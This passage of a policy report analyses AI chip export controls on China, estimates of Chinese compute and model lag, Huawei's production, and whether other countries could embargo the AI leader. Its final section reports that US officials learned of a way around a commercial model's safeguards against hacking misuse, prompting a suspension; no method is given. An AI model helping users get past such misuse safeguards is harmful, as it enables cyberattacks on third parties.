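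Congress wants stricter controls. In early December its leaders agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to be trackable after export. The MATCH Act would make allies align their controls on chipmaking machines with American ones, including controls on the older DUV machines that China still buys. Nvidia had helped defeat a similar bill on chip sales in 2025, but it had much less influence after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly resigned in November 2026 over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

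Under the MATCH Act, Washington would first negotiate with allies. The Senate's version allows 150 days for this, with one possible extension of up to 90 days, and the House version allows 240. If an ally still had not adopted comparable controls, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to that ally's firms. An earlier text would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but lawmakers have since softened the bill to allow it with American permission.

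The Dutch government has lobbied hard against the bill. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", according to *Roundup* (2026) from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The European Commission has also called on Congress to drop the bill, and Germany has objected. CEPA argues that European governments see less reason to give up sales to China because Europe's main security problem is Russia. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

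This dispute resembles the one over the Siberian pipeline, because Washington is again trying to stop allies from selling things they never agreed to withhold. But the Dutch already accept much of the embargo, and are objecting to its extension and to American control over their exports. A fight over older machines could weaken Dutch support for the more important ban on EUV machines. A deadline of five to eight months would also give Chinese firms time to buy more of the machines Washington wants to keep from them.

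### Who broke ranks most?

Allied governments have departed least from the coalition's controls. They were slow to join and resisted each extension, but Japan and the Netherlands tightened their controls after 2022 and have kept them. ASML made large sales of deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines to China, but the agreed list of restricted equipment was narrow, and the Dutch government allowed most of those sales.

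Firms probably did more damage to the controls, especially middlemen in third countries. Nvidia repeatedly designed chips to fit just under the limits, which was legal, and lobbied to sell better ones. But it stopped selling to Megaspeed long before the government acted. The effect of smuggling is hard to compare with that of legal sales and rentals because nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought into China.

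The United States has departed furthest from the policy it asked others to support. It dropped the AI Diffusion Rule without a replacement, sold permission to export the H20 and H200, and delayed action against Megaspeed. Nvidia's legal sales to China in one quarter of 2026 were worth more than half of Megaspeed's known imports up to November 2025, and only some of Megaspeed's chips may have gone to China. The United States also imposed most of the controls and still bans exports of its best chips, so it remains the coalition's strictest member. But its reversals give allies a reason to wait before giving up more sales.

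## Have the chip controls slowed China's AI?

The chip controls have probably delayed China's AI models by a few months. They also account for much of the three-to-four-year gap between China's own AI chips and Nvidia's. The delay is shorter for models because Chinese AI developers can rent, stockpile or smuggle foreign chips and learn from foreign models, while Chinese chipmakers need lithography machines that ASML is not allowed to sell them and that no Chinese firm can yet replace.

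### How much compute China has

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of the AI compute (processing power) supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch, a research organisation, measures compute in H100-equivalents, so a chip that does arithmetic twice as fast as Nvidia's H100 counts as two. According to Epoch's yearly figures, quoted in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, the American share of new compute was 60 to 63 percent in 2022–24, 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China received 18 percent of the world's AI chips but about 10 percent of the compute, so its average chip was a little over half as powerful as the world average.

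These shares are based on where the chips are located, so they leave out the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from spring 2026, includes it.

| Source of China's compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
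| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that leading chip designers had sold worldwide. Rented chips make up more than a third of the total, whereas the Institute for Progress forecast that they would make up a quarter by the end of 2026. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows the real figure.

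A companion ChinaTalk article also reached 2.8 million by estimating how much compute China's AI services and training runs need. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second estimate depends on an assumption about how many chips are in use. It starts from a minimum of about 558,000 H100-equivalents and assumes that only 20 percent of China's chips are working at any moment. The article gives 10 to 30 percent as a reasonable range, which would put the total between 1.9 and 5.6 million.

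The smuggling estimate may be low. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines court cases and news reports about chips that left legal supply chains with reports on how much Chinese dealers sell. The known allegations add up to almost 300,000. The rest depends mainly on what share of smuggling is detected, which Epoch puts anywhere between 10 and 80 percent.

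China also has less compute in any one place. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The compute in newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, the roughly sevenfold American advantage over China in compute supplied since 2022 equals a little over two years of growth.

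### What Huawei can make

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and SMIC makes a growing share of them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so Huawei's output would equal about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's would equal 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch's range.

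Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

Even this output depends on foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites an estimate that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) from TSMC. Chinese firms also bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the last months of 2024, just before the United States restricted it. HBM supplies the processor with data, and without it a fast chip sits idle much of the time.

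Epoch estimates that about a third of Huawei's chips in 2026 use stockpiled or smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM), half use slower memory that China can make in large quantities, and only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. The stockpile should run out during 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, is expanding quickly, and Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But Nvidia will also get more computation out of each gigabyte, so its advantage in compute will fall only from about 200-fold to 100-fold. Under Epoch's optimistic forecast for Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's likely output in 2028.

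SMIC also has production problems. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites an estimate that only 26 percent of the chips from SMIC's 7-nanometre process work, compared with 90 percent at TSMC. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that an Ascend chip takes around eight months from raw wafer to finished product, compared with about three at TSMC for similar technology. SMIC may still have enough capacity. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* predicted in 2025 that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck by the end of that year, which fits Epoch's later finding that memory is the main constraint.

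Epoch's comparison understates China's output in some ways. Chinese firms other than Huawei made more than a fifth of the home-made compute in ChinaTalk's count. One of them, Cambricon, aimed to make 500,000 chips in 2026, although Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* notes that it competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers. Arithmetic speed is also only one measure. Measured by how fast the chips can move data to and from memory, Huawei's output of chips with Chinese HBM is 1.4 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026 and rises to 3.2 percent in 2028.

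Huawei also makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its current system connects 384 chips at high speed and its planned one 8,192, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard system. Distant chips in the planned system have to share connections, so it works well only if the software keeps most of the traffic between nearby chips.

### Home-made lithography machines

China has made the least progress in lithography. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, its best-known lithography company, announced a machine for 28-nanometre chips in 2023, but Heffernan reports that no factory has ever used it. The 28-nanometre process is several generations older than the one SMIC uses for Huawei's chips. SMIC relies on ASML's deep ultraviolet machines, which need several passes to print the finest patterns. Each extra pass adds expense, takes time and can ruin more chips.

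Epoch AI thinks Chinese firms are unlikely to produce advanced lithography machines before 2030. Until then, SMIC cannot go beyond a process roughly equivalent to 5 nanometres. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips.

Huawei hopes to get around this by stacking two or more layers of circuits. It aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. TSMC plans to introduce such a process in 2029. Huawei's first stacked AI chip is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's. Stacking is attractive partly because the controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of such machines, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter. But large AI chips are much harder to stack than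 phone chips, because they run hotter and a single defect can ruin the whole stack.

### How far Chinese models trail

*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the best Chinese models are about six and a half months behind the best American ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. It also reports a joint American and British assessment, which found that Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, performed significantly below the newest American models in cyber capabilities. Both findings could be right, because the index measures general ability, while the assessment tested one model on cyber tasks alone, where the gap could be larger.

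Other comparisons make the gap look tiny. Stanford's 2026 AI Index reported an American lead of 2.7 percent, and The News International's *US China AI gap hits near zero, Stanford report shows* took this to mean that most of the American lead was gone. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The best American model scored 1,503 points in March 2026 and the best Chinese one 1,464. Arena's scale works like chess ratings, so a 39-point lead means that people prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. This is a small difference, but many of the questions people ask on Arena may be too easy to separate the best models.

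Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate the two sides as equal in AI models but the G7 and its partners as dominant in semiconductors. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues instead that tests have consistently put China's models months behind, and that American observers doubt these tests because they fear a hidden Chinese advantage.

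### Why a small gap is hard to interpret

A gap of six and a half months could mean that the controls barely matter, because good models depend more on talented researchers than on chips. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*, about 37 percent of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32 percent for American ones.

It could also mean that Chinese developers trained their models on chips the controls were supposed to keep from them. According to Singh, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all used Nvidia's Blackwell chips for their latest models. Moonshot is also accused of training partly on restricted chips in countries such as Thailand. The Chinese embassy calls the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded.

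The companies' publications do little to settle the question. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no evidence of which hardware was used for at least 40 percent of top models. Among notable developers, only the Chinese firm Zhipu documented training on Huawei's chips.

Chinese developers may also have closed part of the gap by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The Institute for Progress estimates that American developers use about 16 times as much compute for training, and that this alone would give them a 13-month lead. Distillation removes about half of that lead, leaving the gap of six and a half months. If this is right, the controls have set Chinese developers back by more than the gap suggests, but distilling American models has made up for much of the loss.

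Having 16 times as much compute can amount to a lead of only 13 months because developers also learn to get more from each chip. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the compute for training notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. At that rate alone, a 16-fold increase takes nearly two years. The estimate of 13 months fits if better methods also triple what developers can get from a given amount of compute every year. A follower that learns these methods can match an older American model with much less compute than the original needed.

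Finally, China might have matched or led the United States without the controls, but spending figures make this less likely. Goldman Sachs expected the five largest American cloud companies to invest about $764 billion in 2026 and China's four largest internet companies about $102 billion. That ratio of 7.5 to 1 is close to the American advantage in compute, so part of the compute gap would probably exist even under free trade. But Chinese firms might invest more if they could buy better chips, so the controls may partly explain their low spending.

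### The case that the controls are working

Supporters of the controls can point to what Chinese developers say and do. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (January 2026) reported that Chinese technology leaders were lowering expectations about the race with America. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for at least a few more years.

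The black market also suggests a shortage. Epoch AI reports that smuggled servers can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Few buyers would pay so much, and give up Nvidia's repairs and support, if they had a good alternative. ChinaTalk's assumption that four fifths of China's chips are idle at any moment seems to conflict with a shortage, but many of those chips may be too old or too scattered for training large models.

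The controls make even legal compute expensive. Chinese firms spent almost $18 billion on Nvidia's H20 chips and got the equivalent of only about 220,000 H100s. Several smuggling cases imply that an H100 is worth about $25,000, and at that price the same money would have bought roughly 720,000 of them. Huawei's chips are also poor value, since Epoch's assumed prices imply that a dollar buys 3.4 times as much arithmetic from Nvidia's B300 as from Huawei's Ascend 950. The disadvantage is smaller for running finished models, which depends more on memory. The H20 was good at this, and the Ascend 950 may match the B300 in memory speed per dollar.

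The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues from production figures that if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026, China would gain more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would also provide slightly more compute than China had in total in spring 2026, by ChinaTalk's estimate. But the council overstates Huawei's deficit when it claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. By Epoch's figures, a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be almost four times Nvidia's.

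### The case that they are failing

Critics of the controls usually cite DeepSeek first, whose R1 model came within 5 points of the best American model on Arena in February 2025. A Stanford analysis cited by Time found that more than half of the researchers behind R1 had never left China to study or work. The controls could not have kept their knowledge out of China.

R1 is weaker evidence about chips. Until October 2023, Chinese firms could legally buy Nvidia's H800, which matched the H100 in arithmetic speed. They bought about 116,000, and chips last for years. R1, released early in 2025, could therefore have depended heavily on chips that the first controls allowed.

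Shortages may also have led Chinese developers to use compute more efficiently. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes efficient open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, gaining users worldwide. But efficiency narrows the gap only if American developers cannot copy it. Open publication makes copying easy, and American developers can apply the same methods to far more chips.

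The critics' most serious argument is that China is replacing the foreign supplies that the controls depend on. Officials have reportedly told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Jensen Huang said in May 2026 that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips this year. Chinese developers can also help Huawei improve its software by reporting problems, as American developers have long done for Nvidia.

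*Hard Then, Harder Now* adds that China, unlike the Soviet Union, is good at absorbing the technology it obtains. Lind and Mastanduno also argue that a country can be dangerous with technology that is merely good enough. This second point concerns how much a delay matters and does not show that the controls caused no delay.

DeepSeek's V5 model will be a useful test, because the company plans to train it mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027. DeepSeek said that it had optimised its previous model, V4, released in April 2026, for Huawei's chips, and Reuters reported that some of the training ran on them. Huawei did not specify which stage of training used its chips. Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that training includes both a very expensive first stage, in which a model learns from trillions of words and word fragments, and cheaper later stages.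 If V5 is no further behind than earlier models were, it will be much stronger evidence for the critics than R1 was.

In 2025 a Huawei executive claimed that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. He had an interest in saying so, and Huawei was still using foreign processors and memory.

Statistics on individual firms could show whether controls make Chinese companies more innovative. The study that CEPA cites found more high-quality innovation, but its data end in 2019, before the main chip controls. Such studies are also hard to interpret because Washington tends to restrict the firms advancing fastest. A firm's patents may keep rising after it is added to the Entity List simply because they were already rising. The best comparison is with unlisted firms that were growing equally fast, but even this would miss any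 harm to the unlisted firms, which may lose researchers and chip supplies to the listed ones.

### How long is the delay?

The Institute for Progress's figures allow a rough estimate of the delay for models. If 16 times as much training compute is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth about three and a quarter months. The delay therefore depends on how much more compute Chinese developers would have had without the controls.

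| Training compute without controls, compared with actual | Delay if there were no distillation | Delay with distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 3.3 months | 1.6 months |
| 3.4 times as much | 5.7 months | 2.9 months |
| 16 times as much (equal to the United States) | 13 months | 6.5 months |

China would have had about twice as much compute if it had spent what it paid for H20s and home-made chips on Nvidia's best chips. The middle case applies the Ascend 950's price disadvantage to all of China's compute. This is too pessimistic about rented chips but allows for some extra spending. The last case assumes that Chinese developers would match American budgets, which is unlikely. The controls have therefore probably delayed Chinese models by about 1.5 to 6.5 months, and more likely by less than four.

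This range assumes that training compute grows in line with total compute and that distillation always recovers half the loss. It also leaves out any efficient methods that Chinese developers found only because chips were scarce. Such methods would make the true delay shorter. If American firms could stop distillation, the delay would roughly double.

The delay may also grow, because Chinese developers have been using chips and memory bought before each round of controls, and until November 2026 they could rent chips abroad with few restrictions. But Beijing now causes part of the shortage itself. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip to help its own chipmakers.

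Huawei's AI chips trail Nvidia's by three to four years, which is roughly the longest delay the controls could have caused. Huawei would probably have trailed somewhat even with full access to TSMC, because Nvidia had a long head start in software and chip design. However, Chinese firms might well have made fewer AI chips without the controls, because their customers could have bought better ones from Nvidia.

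None of this amounts to denial, because Chinese models keep reaching the level of earlier American ones and Huawei expects to approach the speed of Nvidia's 2024 chips in 2028. Lithography is the measure that could show denial, because it has a fixed threshold, which China would cross when one of its factories could mass-produce advanced chips on Chinese-made machines. If none can do so by the late 2030s, the controls will have denied China that technology for two decades after the Dutch blocked exports of ASML's most advanced machines to China. Even then, Huawei might have found a way to make competitive chips by stacking older ones.

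## Could the rest of the world embargo the country that leads in AI?

Foreign suppliers could badly slow American AI if they all stopped selling at once, because the United States imports most of the advanced chips it uses. But most of these suppliers rely on American technology, and several also rely on American military protection. Only China has withheld a major input from the United States in recent years. Doing so won it trade concessions but had no visible effect on American AI.

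### Why the larger bloc might win

The Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world offers an economic argument that followers could beat a leader by refusing to trade with it. Its author, Tom Davidson, imagines a future in which AI can do all mental and physical work. An economy could then use its output to make more AI workers, which would produce more output, so growth would keep speeding up. He describes an economy's output after *t* years as

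Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its output at the start and k is a constant. Under this equation the growth rate at any moment is kY, so an economy that is three times as large grows three times as fast. Output becomes infinite at t = 1/(kY₀). That is impossible, but the equation can still describe who pulls ahead in the years before.

The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. If all other countries formed one trading bloc, the bloc would produce 75 percent and would reach the point of infinite output in a third of the time the United States would take. In the table, world output starts at 100, and k is set so that the United States initially grows 3 percent a year and the bloc 9 percent.

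| Years after the split | American output | Output of the bloc | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 75 | 25% |
| 5 | 29 | 136 | 18% |
| 10 | 36 | 750 | 4.5% |
| 11 | 37 | 7,500 | 0.5% |

The bloc's output becomes infinite after 11.1 years, when the American economy has grown by only 50%. A different k would change the dates, but the bloc would still take a third as long as the United States to reach infinite output.

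This calculation assumes that every country gets the new technology at once. Davidson thinks the country that leads in AI might first grow to more than half of world output. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. (Eight times 25 percent is impossible, but the ratio of American to foreign output is now 1 to 3, and eight times that ratio gives a share of 73 percent.)

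Davidson thinks a leader with more than half of world output could survive an embargo. In his example, trade stops suddenly and every country's output falls by two-thirds. The leader still has more than half of what remains, so it outgrows the others. In the equation, this fall triples the time each side needs but does not change the order. He thinks a leader might accept the delay, because its economy could eventually double every year or even every week. It could also decouple gradually, so its output would grow more slowly but never fall.

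The two sides might not lose equally, though. Suppose the leader has 60 percent of world output. If an embargo cuts its output to a third and the coalition's to a half, each is left with 20 percent of the original world total. For a leader with 70 percent to lose its advantage, its output would have to fall by a factor 2.3 times as large as the coalition's. The coalition would therefore have to choose what to withhold so that the embargo hurt the leader much more than its own members.

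### Objections to the growth argument

Davidson is most worried about diffusion. Followers can copy the leader's discoveries, so the leader may be unable to pull away. He points out that when OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph that made such systems much easier to reproduce. He also expects American AI companies to compete to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. For example, an American AI might tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots, which would then be in Germany.

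A coalition that embargoed the leader would lose much of this. As with the boycott of German science, the followers would cut themselves off from the work they most wanted to copy. Copying might also be too slow to help. If AI sped up the leader's research a hundredfold while foreign engineers still took months to dissect each product, the product would be obsolete before they finished. Followers with access to good AI could copy faster, so their chances depend heavily on whether the leader sells its best models abroad.

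Davidson also considers whether a winning bloc would break up. If 51 of 100 equal members can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Members who foresee this may prefer not to form the bloc. He thinks a shared ideology could prevent such a split, and a single country would not face the problem because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away. By this reasoning, a bloc of every country except the United States would be fragile, since it would have to include China, Japan, India and the European Union.

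Most economists reject the premise that advanced AI would greatly accelerate growth, as Davidson acknowledges. If economies instead keep growing at similar constant rates, their shares of world output do not change, and a larger bloc has no special advantage. The coalition would then have to rely on chokepoints.

### What the United States buys from abroad

About 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 is in the United States, and the compute in newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued but every new chip went to other countries, those countries would have as much compute as the United States after about five months and two and a half times as much after a year.

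This is an upper limit, because Washington could extend the foreign direct product rule to stop TSMC from making chips for those countries. If nobody could then make advanced chips, the United States would keep the 72 percent it already had, so a complete breakdown of the chip trade would preserve the American lead in compute.

A Dutch embargo alone would work slowly. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines and builds about 70 a year. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) notes that TSMC and the other leading chipmakers cannot operate without these machines. But chipmakers could keep running the machines they already own unless ASML also withdrew its engineers and spare parts. TSMC buys many of the machines, so the Dutch would also have to stop supplying Taiwan or persuade it to join the embargo.

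Replacing ASML would be very hard. It began investing in EUV in the mid-1990s, and chipmakers started mass production with the machines only in the late 2010s. The light source alone has over 450,000 components and heats droplets of tin with a laser 50,000 times a second. Only the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors. American engineers would already have some of the expertise, though, because ASML's subsidiary Cymer builds the light source in San Diego.

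South Korean firms dominate fast memory for AI chips, but the American company Micron also makes some. *The two-sided chip-chokepoint war*, an unsigned web page, puts Japan's share at more than half for 14 critical chipmaking materials and about 75 percent for advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on which a lithography machine prints the circuit. Photoresist spoils within months, so chipmakers cannot store enough to last through a long embargo.

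| Input | Position of the suppliers | What American firms could fall back on | Rough time to replace | What Washington could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch lithography | All EUV machines | Machines already installed | A decade or more | Light sources and other components |
| Taiwanese fabrication | Most AI chips | Chips already installed, and factories in the United States | Several years | Design software, machines, military protection |
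| Korean memory | Most of the fast memory for AI | Micron | A few years | Machines, chip orders, military protection |
| Japanese materials | About 75 percent of advanced photoresist | Stocks for some months, and smaller suppliers | A few years | Chips, military protection |
| Chinese rare earths | Most mining and nearly all refining of the heavy ones | Stocks, and mines elsewhere | Several years | Chips, software, access to the American market |

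The replacement times are judgements based on how long similar projects have taken, and a government in an emergency might spend enough to shorten them.

Members of such a coalition could also embargo each other. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of three chemicals to South Korea in a dispute over reparations for colonial rule. Japan made 70 to 90 percent of the world's supply at the time, according to Modern Diplomacy's *The Tech Cold War* (2026), and Korean firms needed the chemicals to make memory chips and screens. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023, but South Korea would still have reason to hesitate before joining an embargo that made it more dependent on Japan.

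### How much leverage does ASML provide?

Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) argue that ASML and the size of the European market give Europe great leverage in the contest over chips. Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* goes further, calling lithography the most important lever in that contest and saying that the United States does not control it.

In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan came to doubt that controlling ASML gives a government leverage over the United States. He interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials about the talks of 2022–24, in which Washington wanted the Dutch to stop selling older DUV machines to China. Any such leverage should have shown in those talks.

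In October 2022 the United States restricted its own makers of chipmaking tools before the Dutch had agreed to anything, and an American official called this a "down payment". The Dutch later promised controls but let ASML ship machines to China until January 2024. ASML reportedly sent 21 in October 2023 and 16 in November.

The former officials gave Dylan a less flattering account. The two governments had agreed the full timetable for the Dutch controls in advance. When American officials found out about the extra shipments they complained, and the Dutch revoked the licences. Washington could have used the foreign direct product rule from the start to block sales by ASML, and one official compared it to a "pistol on the table". The American officials held back mainly because they wanted to repair alliances, and some worried that foreign firms would design American parts out of their products.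 None of them mentioned Dutch retaliation as a reason.

Dylan concludes that a chokepoint gives a middle power leverage only under three conditions. The leading country cannot easily replace the input, it would lose more than the country withholding it, and the withholding country can survive retaliation for long enough. The Netherlands meets the first condition but probably fails the other two, because ASML builds EUV machines under an American licence and cannot finish one without a light source from San Diego. If the Dutch stopped deliveries, the United States could shut down ASML's production for every customer. That would also hurt the Dutch economy, since ASML spent 16 billion euros on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU.

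However, the Dutch never threatened to cut off American customers. The interviews are good evidence that American officials did not expect such a threat, but weaker evidence of what would have happened if the Dutch had made one. The talks were also about sales to a third country, China, and a government that thought its survival was at stake might accept losses that the Dutch would not accept to protect those sales.

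Adding Taiwan, South Korea and Japan to the coalition would help with the second condition, because the United States would lose far more than lithography machines, but it would make the third harder to meet. Japan and South Korea are American military allies, and Taiwan would probably need American help against a Chinese invasion. Pham and Scholten argue that dependence on chips could help deter a war over Taiwan. If so, a Taiwanese embargo would remove one American reason to defend the island. The largest penalty would therefore fall on members that joined, whereas in the earlier example with five suppliers, a member stayed loyal only if it expected to lose more by leaving than by staying.

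### China's rare-earth controls

China comes closer to meeting Dylan's conditions. It is the main supplier of several minerals, has a large economy, does not depend on American protection and is already subject to American chip controls. It also gained experience in 2010, when it cut its rare-earth exports and Japanese firms ran short.

In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and some very hard materials to the United States, one day after Washington had tightened its chip export controls. On 4 April 2025, in a fight over tariffs, it began requiring licences to export seven of the heavier rare earths, which go into strong magnets for motors and weapons. Foreign carmakers soon ran short of magnets, and Ford stopped production at its Chicago plant for about a week in May.

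On 9 October 2025 China announced a much broader rule, which *The two-sided chip-chokepoint war* describes as modelled on American controls. Foreign companies would have needed Chinese permission to export goods containing even tiny amounts of certain Chinese rare earths. Officials would have decided case by case whether to allow exports for use in advanced chips. The rule could have reached TSMC and ASML much as the foreign direct product rule does.

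Trump threatened to add a 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods, but three weeks later he and Xi Jinping agreed on a truce. China suspended the October rule until 10 November 2026 and also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. The United States lowered some tariffs and suspended its new restrictions on firms owned by companies on the Entity List. China promised to approve exports more readily but kept the licensing system from April 2025, so it could still restrict supplies quickly if relations worsened.

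The rare-earth threat worked as a sanction. Within weeks, Washington changed its conduct and gave up an export control it had just introduced. But tariffs were also hurting both countries, so the threat may not have been the only reason.

There is no sign that China's controls slowed American AI. The American share of new AI compute rose in 2025 and again in the first half of 2026. AI chips contain very little rare earth, and the sharpest shortages were in magnets for cars and other machines. The October rule might have hurt chipmaking more, but China suspended it before it could have much effect. A longer embargo would give other countries more reason to open mines and refineries, but these can fail once Chinese supplies return. The Mountain Pass mine in California failed this way after the 2010 shock.

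### Proposals for middle powers

Writers on AI policy use the term "middle powers" for countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which have advanced industries but cannot match the United States or China in AI. Some of these writers have proposed that middle powers use their place in the supply chain to slow both leaders.

One proposed treaty aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Members would ban exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. Non-members could end the embargo against them by joining a system of inspections. The treaty would start with a few middle powers, which would use trade to make others join. Its supporters would need to keep every country, including the United States, below a certain threshold, but would not need to overtake the United States.

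In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht thinks middle powers might try to slow AI if they expect to lose from it. The supply chain for compute is long, so a determined country could disrupt it at a single link, for example by restricting exports of ASML's machines. He concedes that this might go against the economic interests of the Netherlands and the EU.

An equal ban on both superpowers would hurt the United States much more than China, because existing controls already keep EUV machines and the best AI chips from China. The US lead over China would probably shrink, and Washington would have a strong reason to treat the middle powers as helping Beijing, whatever they intended.

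The members would also have to care about the goal more than they seem to now. In the five-supplier example, a member that valued the embargo at more than three times its usual sales would withhold as long as the others did. A government that believed superintelligence could destroy its country would value the embargo that highly. So far, middle powers have made much weaker commitments. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that 20 countries and the EU issued a joint statement in favour of measures to control the most advanced AI models, but the statement was only a call to action. In November 2026, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Canada were among the countries that endorsed another declaration, led by France. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reports that the declaration is voluntary and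 that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it.

Other advisers want middle powers to bargain with the leader rather than embargo it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* opposes both self-sufficiency and cutting valuable partnerships, and sees the best opportunity in robotics and industrial AI. Forethought recommends building factories, robots and semiconductors, which powerful AI will need, and advises against trying to catch up in the most advanced models. This would give middle powers something to withhold later, but they could withhold it only if they could bear the consequences better than the Netherlands can now.

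Europe could also refuse to buy American AI. American AI companies need foreign revenue to pay for training and data centres, which gives Europe some leverage, though The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* says "it's not much". A boycott would leave European companies with weaker models or Chinese ones. Chinese models that a company can run on its own computers would be harder to cut off, but the company would still rely on Chinese developers for better versions.

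### The directive of June 2026

In June 2026 the United States, the leading country, briefly withheld its own technology from everyone else. On 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals. Fable 5 was available to the public. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and far fewer customers could use it. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic turned both models off for everybody instead of trying to sort its users by nationality.

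The government cited national security without giving details. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic argued that the method had found only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The company had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, but it had let the British government's AI Security Institute and outside firms test the safeguards before the launch.

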